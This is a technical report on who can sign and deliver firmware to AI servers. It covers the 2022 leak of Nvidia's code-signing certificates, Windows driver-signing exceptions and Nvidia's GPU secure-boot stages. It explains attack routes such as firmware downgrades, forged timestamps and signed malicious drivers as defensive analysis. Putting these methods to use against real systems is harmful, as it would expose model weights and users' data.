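# Firmware signing keys and vendor update authority in AI servers

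## Who can change the firmware of an AI server

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's hardware beneath the operating system. It stays in the device when the power goes off, according to the announcement of firmware guidelines by NIST, the US standards agency. Reinstalling the operating system normally leaves it in place too. A server built for artificial intelligence (AI) contains dozens of chips with their own firmware. Each chip normally runs new firmware only if someone has signed it with a particular secret key, called a signing key, which the chip's maker or the server's maker usually holds.

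Changing the firmware requires a signature that the chip will accept and a way to get the signed code onto the chip. The second is update authority, the practical power to decide which signed firmware reaches a device, and when. A person with both can replace the low-level code on a machine that holds a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), its users' prompts and its outputs. What a person can do with only one depends on the checks inside each chip.

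### The devices and their signers

Nvidia's DGX B300 is a server with eight GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI. Nvidia's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, released in July 2026, has 21 entries for components with firmware, only one of which is for the GPUs' boot code. The table groups these components and adds retimers, which appear in other servers, and the host processor's microcode, which is usually included in the boot firmware.

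| Device | Its job | Usual signer |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, and the NVSwitch chips that link GPUs | Computation; traffic between GPUs | Nvidia |
| Network interface card (NIC), and DPU (a network card with its own processors and operating system) | Traffic between servers | Nvidia, for its ConnectX and BlueField cards |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Remote management, even when the server is off | The server's maker |
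| Boot firmware (BIOS) | Starts the host processor and loads the operating system | The server's maker |
| Host processor microcode | Controls the processor's internal operation | Intel or AMD |
| PCIe switches and retimers | Route and clean up signals between chips | The chip's maker, such as Broadcom or Astera Labs |
| Solid-state drives | Storage | The drive's maker, such as Micron or Samsung |
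| Power supplies and small logic chips | Power and start-up order | The part's maker or the server's |

The lower rows are the least certain, because Nvidia's release notes list the makers of parts but not the holders of the signing keys, and a power supply may not check signatures at all. The column follows the usual arrangement for devices with secure boot, in which the device runs only what its manufacturer has signed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes this arrangement.

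NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, for the preceding model, names eight outside makers: Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron, Kioxia, Delta and LiteOn. Including Nvidia, that gives a rough count of nine, though a single server probably has fewer because the list includes alternative drives and power supplies. The same release also adds a Microsoft key to the boot firmware, under Nvidia's own top-level key. The holder of a key of that type can authorise changes to the list of boot software that the server accepts. Network cards also carry a small boot program, and NVIDIA (2025) describes moving the ConnectX-7's boot program to signatures under a newer Microsoft certificate authority.

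The company that signs firmware need not have written it. NVIDIA's *DGX A100 System Firmware Update Container Version 26.2.1* lists BMC fixes for potential vulnerabilities reported by AMI, a supplier of BMC and boot firmware. The server's operator therefore depends on AMI's programmers, whoever signs the firmware. A system's trusted base is all the hardware, code and people that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. For an eight-GPU server, this includes about ten companies before anyone installs an operating system.

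### What a signature proves

A signer has a pair of keys, one private and one public. To sign a firmware image, the signer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the image changes, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the image, but making a new signature that passes the check requires the private key.

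According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a signature shows that nobody has altered the code since it was signed and that the holder of a particular key controlled the code at that moment. The paper also distinguishes three roles: a developer writes and submits the code, a signer manages the keys and approves the request, and a verifier (here, the chip) checks the result. The signer may examine the code before approving it, but the verifier cannot detect whether this happened.

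A valid signature shows who approved the code, or at least whose key signed it, but not whether the code is harmless. Verification uses a hash, a key and a signature, none of which describes how the code behaves. An honest engineer can sign an image with a serious flaw, and an intruder in the build system can insert a back door into an image that the company then signs in good faith. Cooper and colleagues therefore list the theft of a private key and the signing of malicious code as distinct threats. Protecting the key better helps prevent theft but does little to stop malicious code from being signed.

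### The acceptance rule

Kelly, in *Hardware Secure Boot*, sets out the check for the Open Compute Project, a group in which cloud companies and hardware makers share designs. It depends on fuses, bits on a chip that can change once and never change back. During provisioning, the manufacturer burns a hash of the signer's public key into them. When the device starts, code fixed permanently in the chip goes through these steps:

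1. It copies the signer's public key and the first piece of firmware from storage into memory inside the chip. Copying both before checking either prevents an attacker from swapping the file between the check and its use.
2. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the fuses.
3. If they match, it uses the key to verify the signature on the firmware. If they do not, it tries the next boot device, logs the failure and looks for a recovery image, which has to pass the same kind of check.

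The permanent code is the device's root of trust, the component that nothing earlier checks. Each piece of firmware that passes can then verify the next. Kelly also requires anti-rollback, a rule that makes the device refuse firmware older than a recorded minimum version. Put together, a device accepts an image only if

H(K) = F, and Verify(K, image, signature) succeeds, and v ≥ v_min

where K is the public key that came with the image, H(K) its hash, F the hash in the fuses, v the image's security version and v_min the stored minimum.

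Without the key comparison, the rest of the check is worthless, because the public key arrives with the image. Anyone could generate a new key pair, sign any image and include the matching public key. The comparison blocks this attack, but it doesn't stop someone who has the genuine private key. Since a manufacturer can burn the same key hash into a whole product line, one stolen key may work on every unit.

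The signature check stops anyone from altering an approved image, but it protects only what the signature covers. In *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On*, an article from the chip maker Astera Labs, Chhodavdia warns that many designs sign the main firmware but leave configuration files, recovery images or diagnostics unauthenticated. An attacker who can change a file that controls how the firmware behaves may not need to change the firmware itself.

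The version check stops a device from going back to firmware with a known flaw. When a company fixes a flaw, the old image keeps its valid signature, so a device that checked only keys and signatures would still accept it. The *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes a way to prevent this in Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips from CHIPS Alliance, a consortium for open chip designs. The device stores the minimum allowed version in fuses, and each increase burns one more bit, so the minimum can only go up.

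The minimum does not have to match the version in use. In the specification's example, a device runs version 10 with a minimum of 7, so it still accepts 7, 8 and 9. This gap is deliberate, because it lets the operator go back if version 10 crashes under load. With a minimum of 10, the operator would have to wait for a newer release. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* includes "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade" among its standard procedures, so downgrading is an ordinary part of running these machines. The drawback is that installing an older version can bring back flaws fixed in versions 8 to 10, which an attacker could then exploit. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses, also warns that an attacker who could falsely raise the counter might leave the device unusable.

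### Signing firmware and delivering it

Firmware can reach an AI server by many routes. On DGX servers, according to Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps*, the BMC can take one bundle and update the boot firmware, PCIe switches, retimers and power supplies from it. Anyone with an administrator's password for the BMC can start that process. When another company builds the server, its own tools may deliver the firmware. Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*, for example, concerns firmware for Nvidia's GPU board that arrives as a Dell package through Dell's management controller. Whoever installs Nvidia's GPU driver typically delivers firmware too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), which traced how an H100 GPU starts, found that Nvidia typically ships the code for the processor that manages the GPU inside its ordinary driver releases.

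An attacker who has the signing key but no way to deliver firmware can produce an image that every matching device would run, but can't install it. To do that, the attacker needs an administrator who installs firmware from an unofficial site, control of the vendor's download server, or access to machines in transit. The stolen key is still dangerous because a copy will still work next year, the owner may not notice that it exists, and the thief can sell it to someone who already has a way to deliver firmware.

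An attacker who can deliver firmware but has no signing key is probably the more common case, since any intruder who takes over a host or its BMC may be in that position. Gu and colleagues describe such an attacker in the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data on its way to the GPU. The attacker controls the host, can reach the GPU through the BMC and may try to replace its firmware. They cannot run their own code on a device that checks signatures properly, but they can withhold a security fix, or install an old image that the vendor signed and exploit the flaw in it.

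If version 8 has a vulnerability that version 9 fixed, a device whose minimum allowed version is 7 will still accept a downgrade to version 8, which passes every check. MITRE's *Firmware Update Rollbacks Allowed* describes an observed case in network equipment. The hacking group BlackTech downgraded Cisco firmware, then used the older version's vulnerabilities to patch its own code into memory without a signing key. It moved from companies' subsidiaries into their headquarters.

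An attacker with both powers can meet all three conditions by writing the code, signing it, giving it whatever version number the device requires and installing it. The attacker may also be able to make the change hard to undo. In the Caliptra design, signed images specify when the device raises its minimum version number, so a malicious image could make the device reject every good version the vendor has released so far. The vendor would then have to sign a new version with a high enough number, and somebody would have to install it. Vendors legitimately hold both powers whenever their customers install updates as they arrive, so an intrusion at a vendor, or pressure on one, matters much more than an intrusion at a single customer.

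An attacker with neither the signing key nor the vendor's update authority needs a flaw in the firmware already running, a flaw in the signature check, or physical access. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common physical method, which is to disturb the chip's supply voltage as it checks the signature, so that an unprotected chip wrongly accepts the image. A flaw in running firmware may give control only until the next restart if permanent code checks the signature at every restart. Kelly warns against designs in which only the updatable firmware checks new images, because an attacker who exploits that firmware once can then make the change last. Several baseboard management controllers (BMCs) have had flaws that let attackers install their own firmware without a key.

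### What malicious firmware could reach

An AI server's most valuable data, including weights, prompts and outputs, is exposed in the GPU's memory because, as Gu and colleagues point out, code and data must be in plaintext there while the GPU works on them. Malicious firmware on the processors that manage the GPU could plausibly read or alter all of this data. Confidential computing does not remove this risk, because it encrypts data on the way to the GPU but relies on the GPU's firmware being trustworthy. To get a large set of weights out of the building, the attacker would still need a path through the host or the network.

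A network card's firmware could be used for spying because the card sits on the accelerator's data path. Petrie and Aarne chose the card for the same reason when they proposed rebuilding it as a monitor that checks what AI developers do with their chips. Firmware there could copy or change any unencrypted data that passes through the card. That data may include pieces of a model during training across many servers, or prompts and outputs when the model serves users. Nvidia also lets other devices on the server read GPU memory directly, though Petrie and Aarne note that its confidential computing mode blocked this as of April 2025.

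The BMC's ability to restart the server and install firmware on other parts matters more than what it can read. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes one start-up sequence in which a BMC-like component supplies the chip's firmware at every cold start. An attacker who can sign BMC firmware and get it installed can therefore deliver firmware to much of the rest of the machine. This doesn't give the attacker the other devices' signing keys, but it does let the attacker send those devices old images.

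Boot firmware runs before the operating system and can tamper with the system as it loads, so on an ordinary server the firmware can reach everything the host processor handles. Confidential computing limits this access considerably because it doesn't trust the boot firmware and encrypts the workload's memory to protect it from that firmware. Malicious microcode would be worse than malicious boot firmware because microcode runs inside the processor, which does the encrypting.

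Switches and retimers attract less attention because data seems only to pass through them. Chhodavdia, whose employer sells such chips, argues that their number and central position make them a serious risk, and lists misrouting, denial of service and changes that survive reinstalling the operating system. The argument seems right for availability. Reading model weights from a retimer looks much harder, and the article gives no example of it. A drive's firmware could reach stored copies of a model, unless the host encrypts them first. The plausible harm from a power supply's firmware is an outage.

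### Custody, revocation and attestation

Key custody means deciding who can use a signing key and how. It is good practice to keep the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs without ever releasing the key. Kelly recommends two levels of keys. The key whose hash is in the fuses signs only a short list of working keys and can stay offline, while the working keys sign the firmware from day to day. If a working key is stolen, the owner can replace it. An HSM does not check whether what it signs is legitimate, so an intruder who can submit requests to it can get valid signatures without stealing the key. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest that two or more people may need to approve a request. Customers can also hold signing keys, since some devices accept a customer's key or require the customer's signature alongside the vendor's.

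Revocation makes devices stop accepting a key, a certificate or a firmware version. On a chip, this usually means burning more fuses. The fuse list that CHIPS Alliance publishes for Caliptra's boot code has four bits for revoking the manufacturer's elliptic-curve keys. Kelly's rules forbid revoking the last valid key, because the device could then accept no firmware. Under Kelly's scheme, the device must boot from a signed image containing the revocation instruction, so a server that never receives the image continues to accept a stolen key. Operators also have reason to delay updates, because they take time. On a DGX B300, Nvidia estimates that updating the motherboard tray takes 35 minutes if the parts update in parallel and 1 hour 49 minutes if they update one by one.

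Attestation is a signed report from a device stating which firmware it is running. Unlike secure boot, which blocks bad code before it runs, attestation lets someone outside the machine find out afterwards what ran. On an H100, the key that signs the report is based on a secret unique to the chip. The customer's software compares the hashes in the report with reference measurements, which are the published hashes of approved firmware. An image signed with a stolen key passes the signature check, but its hash will not match any published value, as long as the lower-level code that measured it has not been compromised. The comparison does not flag an image that Nvidia itself releases, because Nvidia both signs the firmware and publishes the reference measurements.

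## The 2022 theft of Nvidia's code-signing certificates

Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs and network cards, so an intruder in its network could look for the signing keys or try to slip malicious code into an official release. In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into the network, and it later published some of the stolen files, including two code-signing certificates. A code-signing certificate ties a public key to a named publisher and is issued by a certificate authority, a company that checks publishers' identities. Outsiders soon made new signatures in Nvidia's name, so the matching private keys must have leaked too. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with the matching keys.

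### The intrusion and the leak

Cybersecurity Dive (2022) reported that Nvidia discovered the intrusion on 23 February. The fullest official account of the attackers is *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. It describes a loose group of eight to ten known members, some of them juveniles, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. The Board received no evidence that a state was behind them.

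Nvidia did not explain in its statements how the attackers got in. According to the Board, groups of this kind usually deceived employees and help desks, bought stolen passwords, paid insiders or took over phone numbers to intercept login codes. The attackers might have used any of these methods at Nvidia, but that is a guess based on their habits.

Lapsus$ said it had administrator access for about a week and had copied 1 terabyte of data. It first released 20 gigabytes as proof, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). The Board later put the total released at about 150 gigabytes, roughly 15% of what the group claimed to have. Lapsus$ also said that Nvidia had hacked it in return and put ransomware on its machines. HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* repeated this claim with the caveat "if true".

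In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, Nvidia confirmed that the attacker had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" and had begun leaking it. The company said it had found no ransomware on its systems and expected no disruption to its business.

In early March, the security researcher Bill Demirkapi drew attention to the two certificates, both issued by the certificate authority VeriSign. A few hours later, another researcher, Florian Roth, posted examples of malware with Nvidia signatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. The security company Malwarebytes found that the first samples appeared a day after the leak, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022). The Board omits Nvidia's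 name from its entry on the theft, as it did for most victims, but the entry's footnote cites the Malwarebytes article.

The early samples included Mimikatz, which extracts passwords, and several remote-control tools. These usually run as ordinary programs, and a signature mostly helps them get past security products that trust known publishers. A signed driver is more dangerous because it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can switch off security software and read the host's memory. Windows normally refuses to load a kernel driver without a trusted signature, so the certificates were most valuable to people who wanted to load one.

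### Why expired certificates still worked

An expired certificate is not supposed to invalidate everything it ever signed. If a company signs a printer driver in 2013 and its certificate expires in 2014, customers still expect to print in 2020. The usual solution is a timestamp, a statement from an independent service that the signature existed at a certain time. The computer then checks that

issue date ≤ signing time ≤ expiry date

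and ignores today's date. Under the rule in Microsoft's *Deprecation of Software Publisher Certificates, Commercial Release Certificates, and Commercial Test Certificates*, a driver with a timestamp from before the expiry date keeps working. Expiry should therefore stop new signatures while leaving old ones alone, provided that nobody can lie about the time.

Windows was more lenient than this with older certificates. For years, driver publishers bought certificates from commercial authorities such as VeriSign, and Microsoft made the Windows kernel trust those authorities through an arrangement called cross-signing. Each publisher kept its own private key. Microsoft (2016) then announced that Windows 10 version 1607 would load new kernel drivers only if Microsoft itself had signed them. To keep existing hardware working, it made three exceptions. Windows would still accept a cross-signed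 driver if:

- the computer had been upgraded from an earlier version of Windows;
- Secure Boot, which checks signatures on the software that starts the computer, was off; or
- the publisher's certificate had an issue date before 29 July 2015.

The third exception depends on the age of the certificate, not the driver. A driver written in 2022 could therefore pass as an old one if its certificate was old enough.

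Both of Nvidia's certificates were issued before the cut-off. The older one, valid from 2011 to 2014, met it by more than three years. The newer one, valid from 2015 to 2018, met it by two days, according to ThreatDown. If VeriSign had issued the newer certificate a week later, a fresh installation of Windows 10 version 1607 with Secure Boot on would have rejected new drivers that relied on it.

The Nvidia certificates had expired, but according to Demirkapi in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022), Windows required a timestamp only for certificates issued after the cut-off. It accepted signatures without a timestamp from earlier certificates, even expired ones. OSR (2015), a site for driver developers, had quoted stricter guidance that a driver without a timestamp would work on Windows 10 only until its certificate expired. Under that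 rule, new signatures from the Nvidia certificates would have needed a false timestamp. Demirkapi was describing how Windows behaved in practice, and later evidence fits that account better.

Some coverage at the time suggested, apparently from a misreading of Microsoft's rules, that the danger was limited to older versions of Windows. *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* said that newer versions required "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, and that Nvidia's were not of this type. Microsoft required such a certificate to open an account for submitting drivers, but its 2016 announcement states that Windows has no such requirement for the drivers themselves. Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* confirms that the exception for old certificates also covered new installations with Secure Boot on.

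### Forged dates

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, later found that attackers had used the same exception to deploy thousands of malicious drivers. They used two free tools, public since 2018 and 2019, that make ordinary signing software work with a false date, so that an expired certificate looks current at the moment of signing. The attacker still needs an unrevoked certificate issued before the cut-off, along with its private key. Talos found more than a dozen certificates, with their keys, in a single file on GitHub. Some came from the 2015 leak at Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company.

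Nvidia's certificates are not on Talos's list, so this research is not evidence that anyone forged dates on Nvidia signatures, but it does show how little protection the expiry date gave certificates of that age. In one case, somebody had removed the copy protection from a commercial disk driver and signed the altered version with another company's certificate. Windows displayed a warning in the signature's details, but the driver ran normally on Windows 10. The part of Windows that loads drivers apparently did little to check whether the timestamp was genuine, as Demirkapi had said.

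Chips that follow the acceptance rule described earlier avoid this particular problem, because they check a version number and not a date.

### Revocation and the driver blocklist

Nvidia could not revoke the certificates itself. Only the certificate authority could do that, by adding them to a certificate revocation list, a published list of certificates that computers should no longer trust. Each computer then has to download and check the list. ThreatDown notes that a computer that has not received the revocation continues to trust the certificate. According to Demirkapi's research, Windows did not enforce revocation when loading drivers. One likely reason is that many drivers load before the computer has a network connection.

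In practice, Microsoft had to decide whether to block the certificates through a Windows update. ThreatDown expected it to hesitate, because Nvidia had used the same certificates for legitimate drivers and blocking them could break customers' graphics cards. Microsoft could instead block individual malicious files by their hashes, but an attacker can change a file's hash by altering a few bytes, then sign it again. Administrators could also write a policy for their own machines specifying which Nvidia drivers could load, an option that David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, publicised at the time.

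Microsoft also distributes a driver blocklist with security updates, and the Windows kernel blocks any driver on it. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) explains that a driver or certificate is added only after someone notices the malware and alerts Microsoft. Talos adds that the list concentrates on legitimate drivers with security flaws, and advises against relying on it to stop malicious ones. When Talos reported its own findings, Microsoft blocked every certificate it had named, including those from the 2015 leak. The blocklist can work once a certificate has been reported, but only on machines with the latest updates.

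### Later misuse

By August 2022 the attackers behind the Cuba ransomware were using a driver signed with one of Nvidia's leaked certificates to try to disable victims' security software, as ransomware gangs often try to do before they encrypt files. According to Sophos, which drew on research by Palo Alto Networks, the gang had exploited a flawed but legitimate driver from the antivirus company Avast before switching to its own.

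Sophos traced eleven related drivers by their upload dates on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. The one with Nvidia's signature appeared on 20 September 2022, more than six months after the leak, and Sophos describes the certificate as already revoked. The upload doesn't prove that an up-to-date copy of Windows would have loaded the driver.

Losing one certificate did not hinder the gang much. Three other drivers in the set used certificates from two Chinese companies, Zhuhai Liancheng and Beijing JoinHope, both of which also appear on Talos's list. Microsoft had signed the remaining seven. The gang, or someone working for it, had somehow got a malicious driver through Microsoft's review. As Cooper and colleagues warned, keeping a key safe does not stop its owner from signing malicious code. The first Microsoft-signed driver appeared six weeks before the Nvidia-signed one, so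 the dates do not fully fit Sophos's account of a progression towards more trusted signatures.

In another of the Board's examples, attackers tried to disable security tools with malicious kernel drivers, using stolen certificates "obtained from another targeted entity", which the Board does not name. The Board cites CrowdStrike's *Scattered Spider Attempts to Avoid Detection with Bring-Your-Own-Vulnerable-Driver Tactic*, published in January 2023. CrowdStrike, whose own security product the attackers were trying to disable, reports that different versions of the driver were signed with certificates stolen from Nvidia and from a company called Global Software, and that another version used a home-made test certificate. The Board's unnamed entity is probably Nvidia.

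It is less clear that the Nvidia signature made much difference there. The signed sample that CrowdStrike analysed in detail used Global Software's certificate. The attackers also brought an old Intel network driver that Windows would load, planning to use a known flaw in it to put their own code into the kernel. Code that enters this way needs no valid signature, so a test certificate was enough for one version. CrowdStrike's software blocked the attempt.

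### Microsoft withdraws trust in 2026

Microsoft closed its cross-signing programme for drivers in 2021, and every certificate in it has since expired, but Windows went on trusting them in some situations until 2026. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) announced on Microsoft's behalf that Windows would stop trusting cross-signed drivers by default, starting with the April 2026 update. Waxman wrote that the programme had led to abuse and theft because it left each publisher to protect its own private key.

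The change covers recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025. Each machine begins in an evaluation mode that records old drivers without blocking them. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a machine moves to enforcement after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server) without loading a driver that the policy would block. Loading one resets the count to zero. This spares businesses that depend on an unusual old driver, but a machine that regularly loads a malicious cross-signed driver could apparently also stay in evaluation indefinitely.

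When enforcement is on, Windows accepts only drivers that Microsoft has signed and a limited list of reputable older ones. An organisation that controls a machine's Secure Boot keys can sign a policy to allow others. A stolen publisher's certificate is therefore much less useful to an attacker than it was in 2022, and security depends more on Microsoft's review of drivers and on how well it protects its own keys.

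Malware still uses old certificates. *Phoning home from the kernel* (Rogue Authority, 2026), an analysis that the AI model Claude carried out and wrote up in November 2026, describes a Windows kernel backdoor signed with a Chinese company's expired certificate. Microsoft has also been closing the other route into the kernel, through flawed drivers. *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that a protection CrowdStrike recommended after the Scattered Spider attack would be on by default. It is designed to stop even a privileged user from altering the kernel's memory.

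### Firmware keys and firmware source code

A person with the stolen certificates could sign a driver that Windows would load, but could not sign firmware that an Nvidia GPU would accept, because the GPU checks its firmware on the chip against a different key. Many AI servers were never exposed to the Windows problem because they run Linux, as Nvidia's own DGX systems normally do.

A malicious driver would still be a serious threat on a Windows machine with an Nvidia GPU. It could read prompts and model weights in the host's memory, unless confidential computing protected them. It could also attempt the kind of firmware downgrade described earlier.

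It is harder to establish whether Lapsus$ took anything directly related to firmware, because most of the detail comes from the group itself. It claimed to have hardware schematics, private tools and "everything about Falcon", a security technology built into Nvidia's GPUs. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) reports that the group also claimed to have source code for drivers and firmware.

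| Material | What Lapsus$ claimed | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Total data | 1 terabyte copied | About 150 gigabytes released, according to the Board |
| Employee credentials | Taken | Nvidia confirmed the theft |
| Windows code-signing certificates | Published by the group | Researchers found malware that used them |
| Driver and firmware source code, schematics, Falcon documents | Taken | Nvidia confirmed only "some" proprietary information |
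| Firmware signing keys | No reported claim | No reported theft |

Firmware source code would help an attacker look for flaws, including flaws in the signature check. It would not let the attacker sign anything unless a developer had left a private key among the files. If Nvidia kept its firmware keys in hardware security modules, an intruder could at most have submitted signing requests. No public evidence suggests that Lapsus$ did so.

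### The demand for a firmware update

Lapsus$ tried to change Nvidia's firmware by extorting the company. In 2021, Nvidia had introduced Lite Hash Rate, a limit that slowed its RTX 30-series gaming cards when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners had been buying so many cards that gamers could not find any. In a message that Sophos reproduced, the attackers told Nvidia to "push an update for all 30 series firmware" that removed the limit, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware files if it did not. They later said the folder held 250 gigabytes, according to Digital Trends.

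On 1 March the attackers changed their demand and told Nvidia to make its GPU drivers open source by 4 March. The Board records that they failed to get the limit removed. They then offered to sell a way around it for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds, and the Board could not determine whether anyone paid.

As far as anyone outside the group knows, Lapsus$ had neither the firmware signing key nor the means to deliver an update to millions of cards. Nvidia had both, and the attackers wanted Nvidia to use them. An update released under threat would still have been a genuine Nvidia release, so it would have passed every check described so far, including attestation. The only obstacle was Nvidia's willingness to refuse, which depended on how much damage it expected from the leak.

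The update would have been easy to deliver, since miners wanted it and would have installed it themselves. Reversing it would have been much harder, because the owners of unlocked cards would have had little reason to install new firmware that restored the limit. Refusal was probably also the better choice because the attackers would have kept their copies of the files whatever Nvidia did, and they changed their terms within days.

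The demand is also weak evidence that Lapsus$ did not have the firmware key. With the key, it could have signed unlocked firmware and sold that without Nvidia's help. But it may have preferred to sell a different product, a tool that it claimed could remove the limit without any change to the firmware. It told its followers that this meant "big money for any miner developer". The claim deserves some caution, because a supposed unlocking tool from another source had turned out to contain malware a week earlier, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*.

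An extortionist who wanted a back door in AI servers could not rely on a public demand, because it would give every customer reason to distrust the next update, and Nvidia's engineers would have to write or approve code that they knew to be malicious. Secretly bribing or threatening one employee with access to the signing system looks more promising. Lapsus$ was already advertising for insiders, and the Board found that it offered up to $20,000 a week for access to telephone companies' systems. Recruiting one employee would not be enough if every firmware signature needed two people's approval, as Cooper and colleagues suggest.

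## How Nvidia signs the firmware of its data-centre GPUs and network cards

Lapsus$ had to ask Nvidia for new firmware because nobody else could sign it. Nvidia is also the only company that can sign firmware for the GPUs it sells for AI. A recent model such as the H100 starts up in stages on several small processors, and each stage verifies the next one's signature before running it. Nvidia signs the code for every stage inside the GPU. It also certifies each chip's identity and publishes the hashes that customers use to check the firmware.

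The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, the older A100 to Ampere, and the newer B200 and B300 to Blackwell.

### Start-up, stage by stage

On some boards, the first chip to act is an external root of trust, a small Microchip controller outside the GPU. It controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, according to an answer in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Gu and colleagues attribute the answer to an Nvidia engineer. Because the controller handles every update to that memory, Nvidia also made it responsible for checking the contents.

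The next stage is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a microcontroller inside the GPU that starts from permanent code when the power comes on. Its updatable firmware must pass two checks, one by the external controller and one by the FSP's permanent code, so someone who defeats only one still can't run altered firmware. A board without the external controller has only the FSP's check.

The FSP then checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which sets up the GPU and manages its resources. A small piece of this firmware runs first and checks the rest, a much larger resource manager.

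| Stage | Signer | What checks it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| External controller's firmware | Probably Nvidia | The controller's permanent code | Server firmware updates |
| FSP's permanent code | None | Nothing | Built into the GPU |
| FSP's updatable firmware | Nvidia | The external controller, if there is one, and the FSP's permanent code | Flash memory on the board |
| First GSP code | Nvidia | The FSP | Usually the driver |
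| GSP resource manager | Nvidia | The first GSP code | Usually the driver |

The last column shows who has update authority. In a typical confidential computing set-up, the cloud provider assigns a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, and the customer's own driver loads the GSP firmware. The customer therefore chooses which version of that firmware runs, and the provider, which controls the host, chooses what goes into the flash memory, but both are limited to what Nvidia has signed.

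### What the FSP verifies

The driver starts the GSP by sending the FSP a single message, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The message gives the location of the first GSP code in memory, along with a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a 3,072-bit RSA signature. The FSP starts the code if the signature is valid and returns an error otherwise.

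SHA-384 produces a hash of 384 bits. In RSA, the public key consists of a large number n, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The signer also has a secret exponent d. If m is the hash, padded to the right length, the signer computes

s = m^d mod n

and the verifier checks that

s^e mod n = m.

The only known general way to find d from the public key is to factor n. Nobody can factor a well-chosen 3,072-bit number with today's computers, but a large quantum computer could, so chip makers are preparing to replace RSA.

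The public key arrives with the code, so the FSP has to compare it with a value that the driver cannot change. The Linux kernel documentation does not specify where that value is stored. The Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) refers to a key fused onto the GPU and describes an on-chip root of trust that verifies the GPU's identity and firmware. The design probably follows the acceptance rule described earlier, with a hash of Nvidia's public key in the fuses.

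The FSP also offers an interface for changing some GPU settings without new firmware, such as memory error correction, the links between GPUs, and confidential computing. The GPU can store a new value and apply it each time it starts. A firmware signature does not show how these settings are configured, so a customer who wants to know has to rely on attestation.

### Changes between generations

Nertney traces Nvidia's firmware checks back to the V100, which used AES to authenticate its boot firmware. AES uses the same secret key to approve firmware and to check it, so each V100 presumably contained a key that could also approve new firmware. RSA avoids this weakness because the chip needs only the public key. With the T4, Nvidia began encrypting firmware to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws. Ampere systems added the external controller, which also checks whether Nvidia has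 revoked the firmware.

At start-up on an Ampere GPU, the driver extracts code from the GPU's boot firmware and then runs a signed loader, called the Booter, on a security processor called SEC2. The Booter loads the GSP's firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have no Booter, and the driver sends a single message to the FSP instead of taking these steps.

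The Linux kernel documentation describes no role for SEC2 in starting the GSP on Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues concluded from Nvidia's driver code that SEC2 can start it. Both accounts could be right if some Blackwell chips start differently.

### The case for a single author, and its cost

Nertney writes that all firmware on an H100 is "authored and signed by NVIDIA". The main argument for requiring signatures is that cloud customers share machines. Cloud providers give customers fairly direct access to GPUs and cannot vet them all, so if a GPU accepted unsigned firmware, one customer could leave a back door that affects the next. Malware that took over the host could do the same. Someone who stole a board or intercepted one during shipping could also do it by rewriting the flash memory. Signature checks prevent all these attackers from installing firmware that Nvidia has not signed,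 and Nertney adds that the hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

Firmware signing stops a GPU's owner, as well as a thief, from running their own firmware on it. In *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, a user called mark-cooper asked whether a GPU could sign a short message to prove that nobody had swapped it for another. The GPU would use its built-in key without entering confidential computing mode, which requires a reset. The reply was that the hardware could do this in principle, but that only Nvidia can write firmware for the GPU, so the user could not build this reasonable security feature.

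Owners also can't inspect the code. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, had to work out the H100's startup process by watching traffic between the driver and the chip and comparing it with patents. They found that public sources conflict on which processor produces the attestation report. An Nvidia talk attributed attestation to the FSP, while the company's patents attribute it to SEC2. According to the answer on Nvidia's forum, the GSP does the signing. Gu and colleagues point out that the discrepancy doesn't affect security if all the candidate processors are trustworthy, but it shows how little an outsider can confirm.

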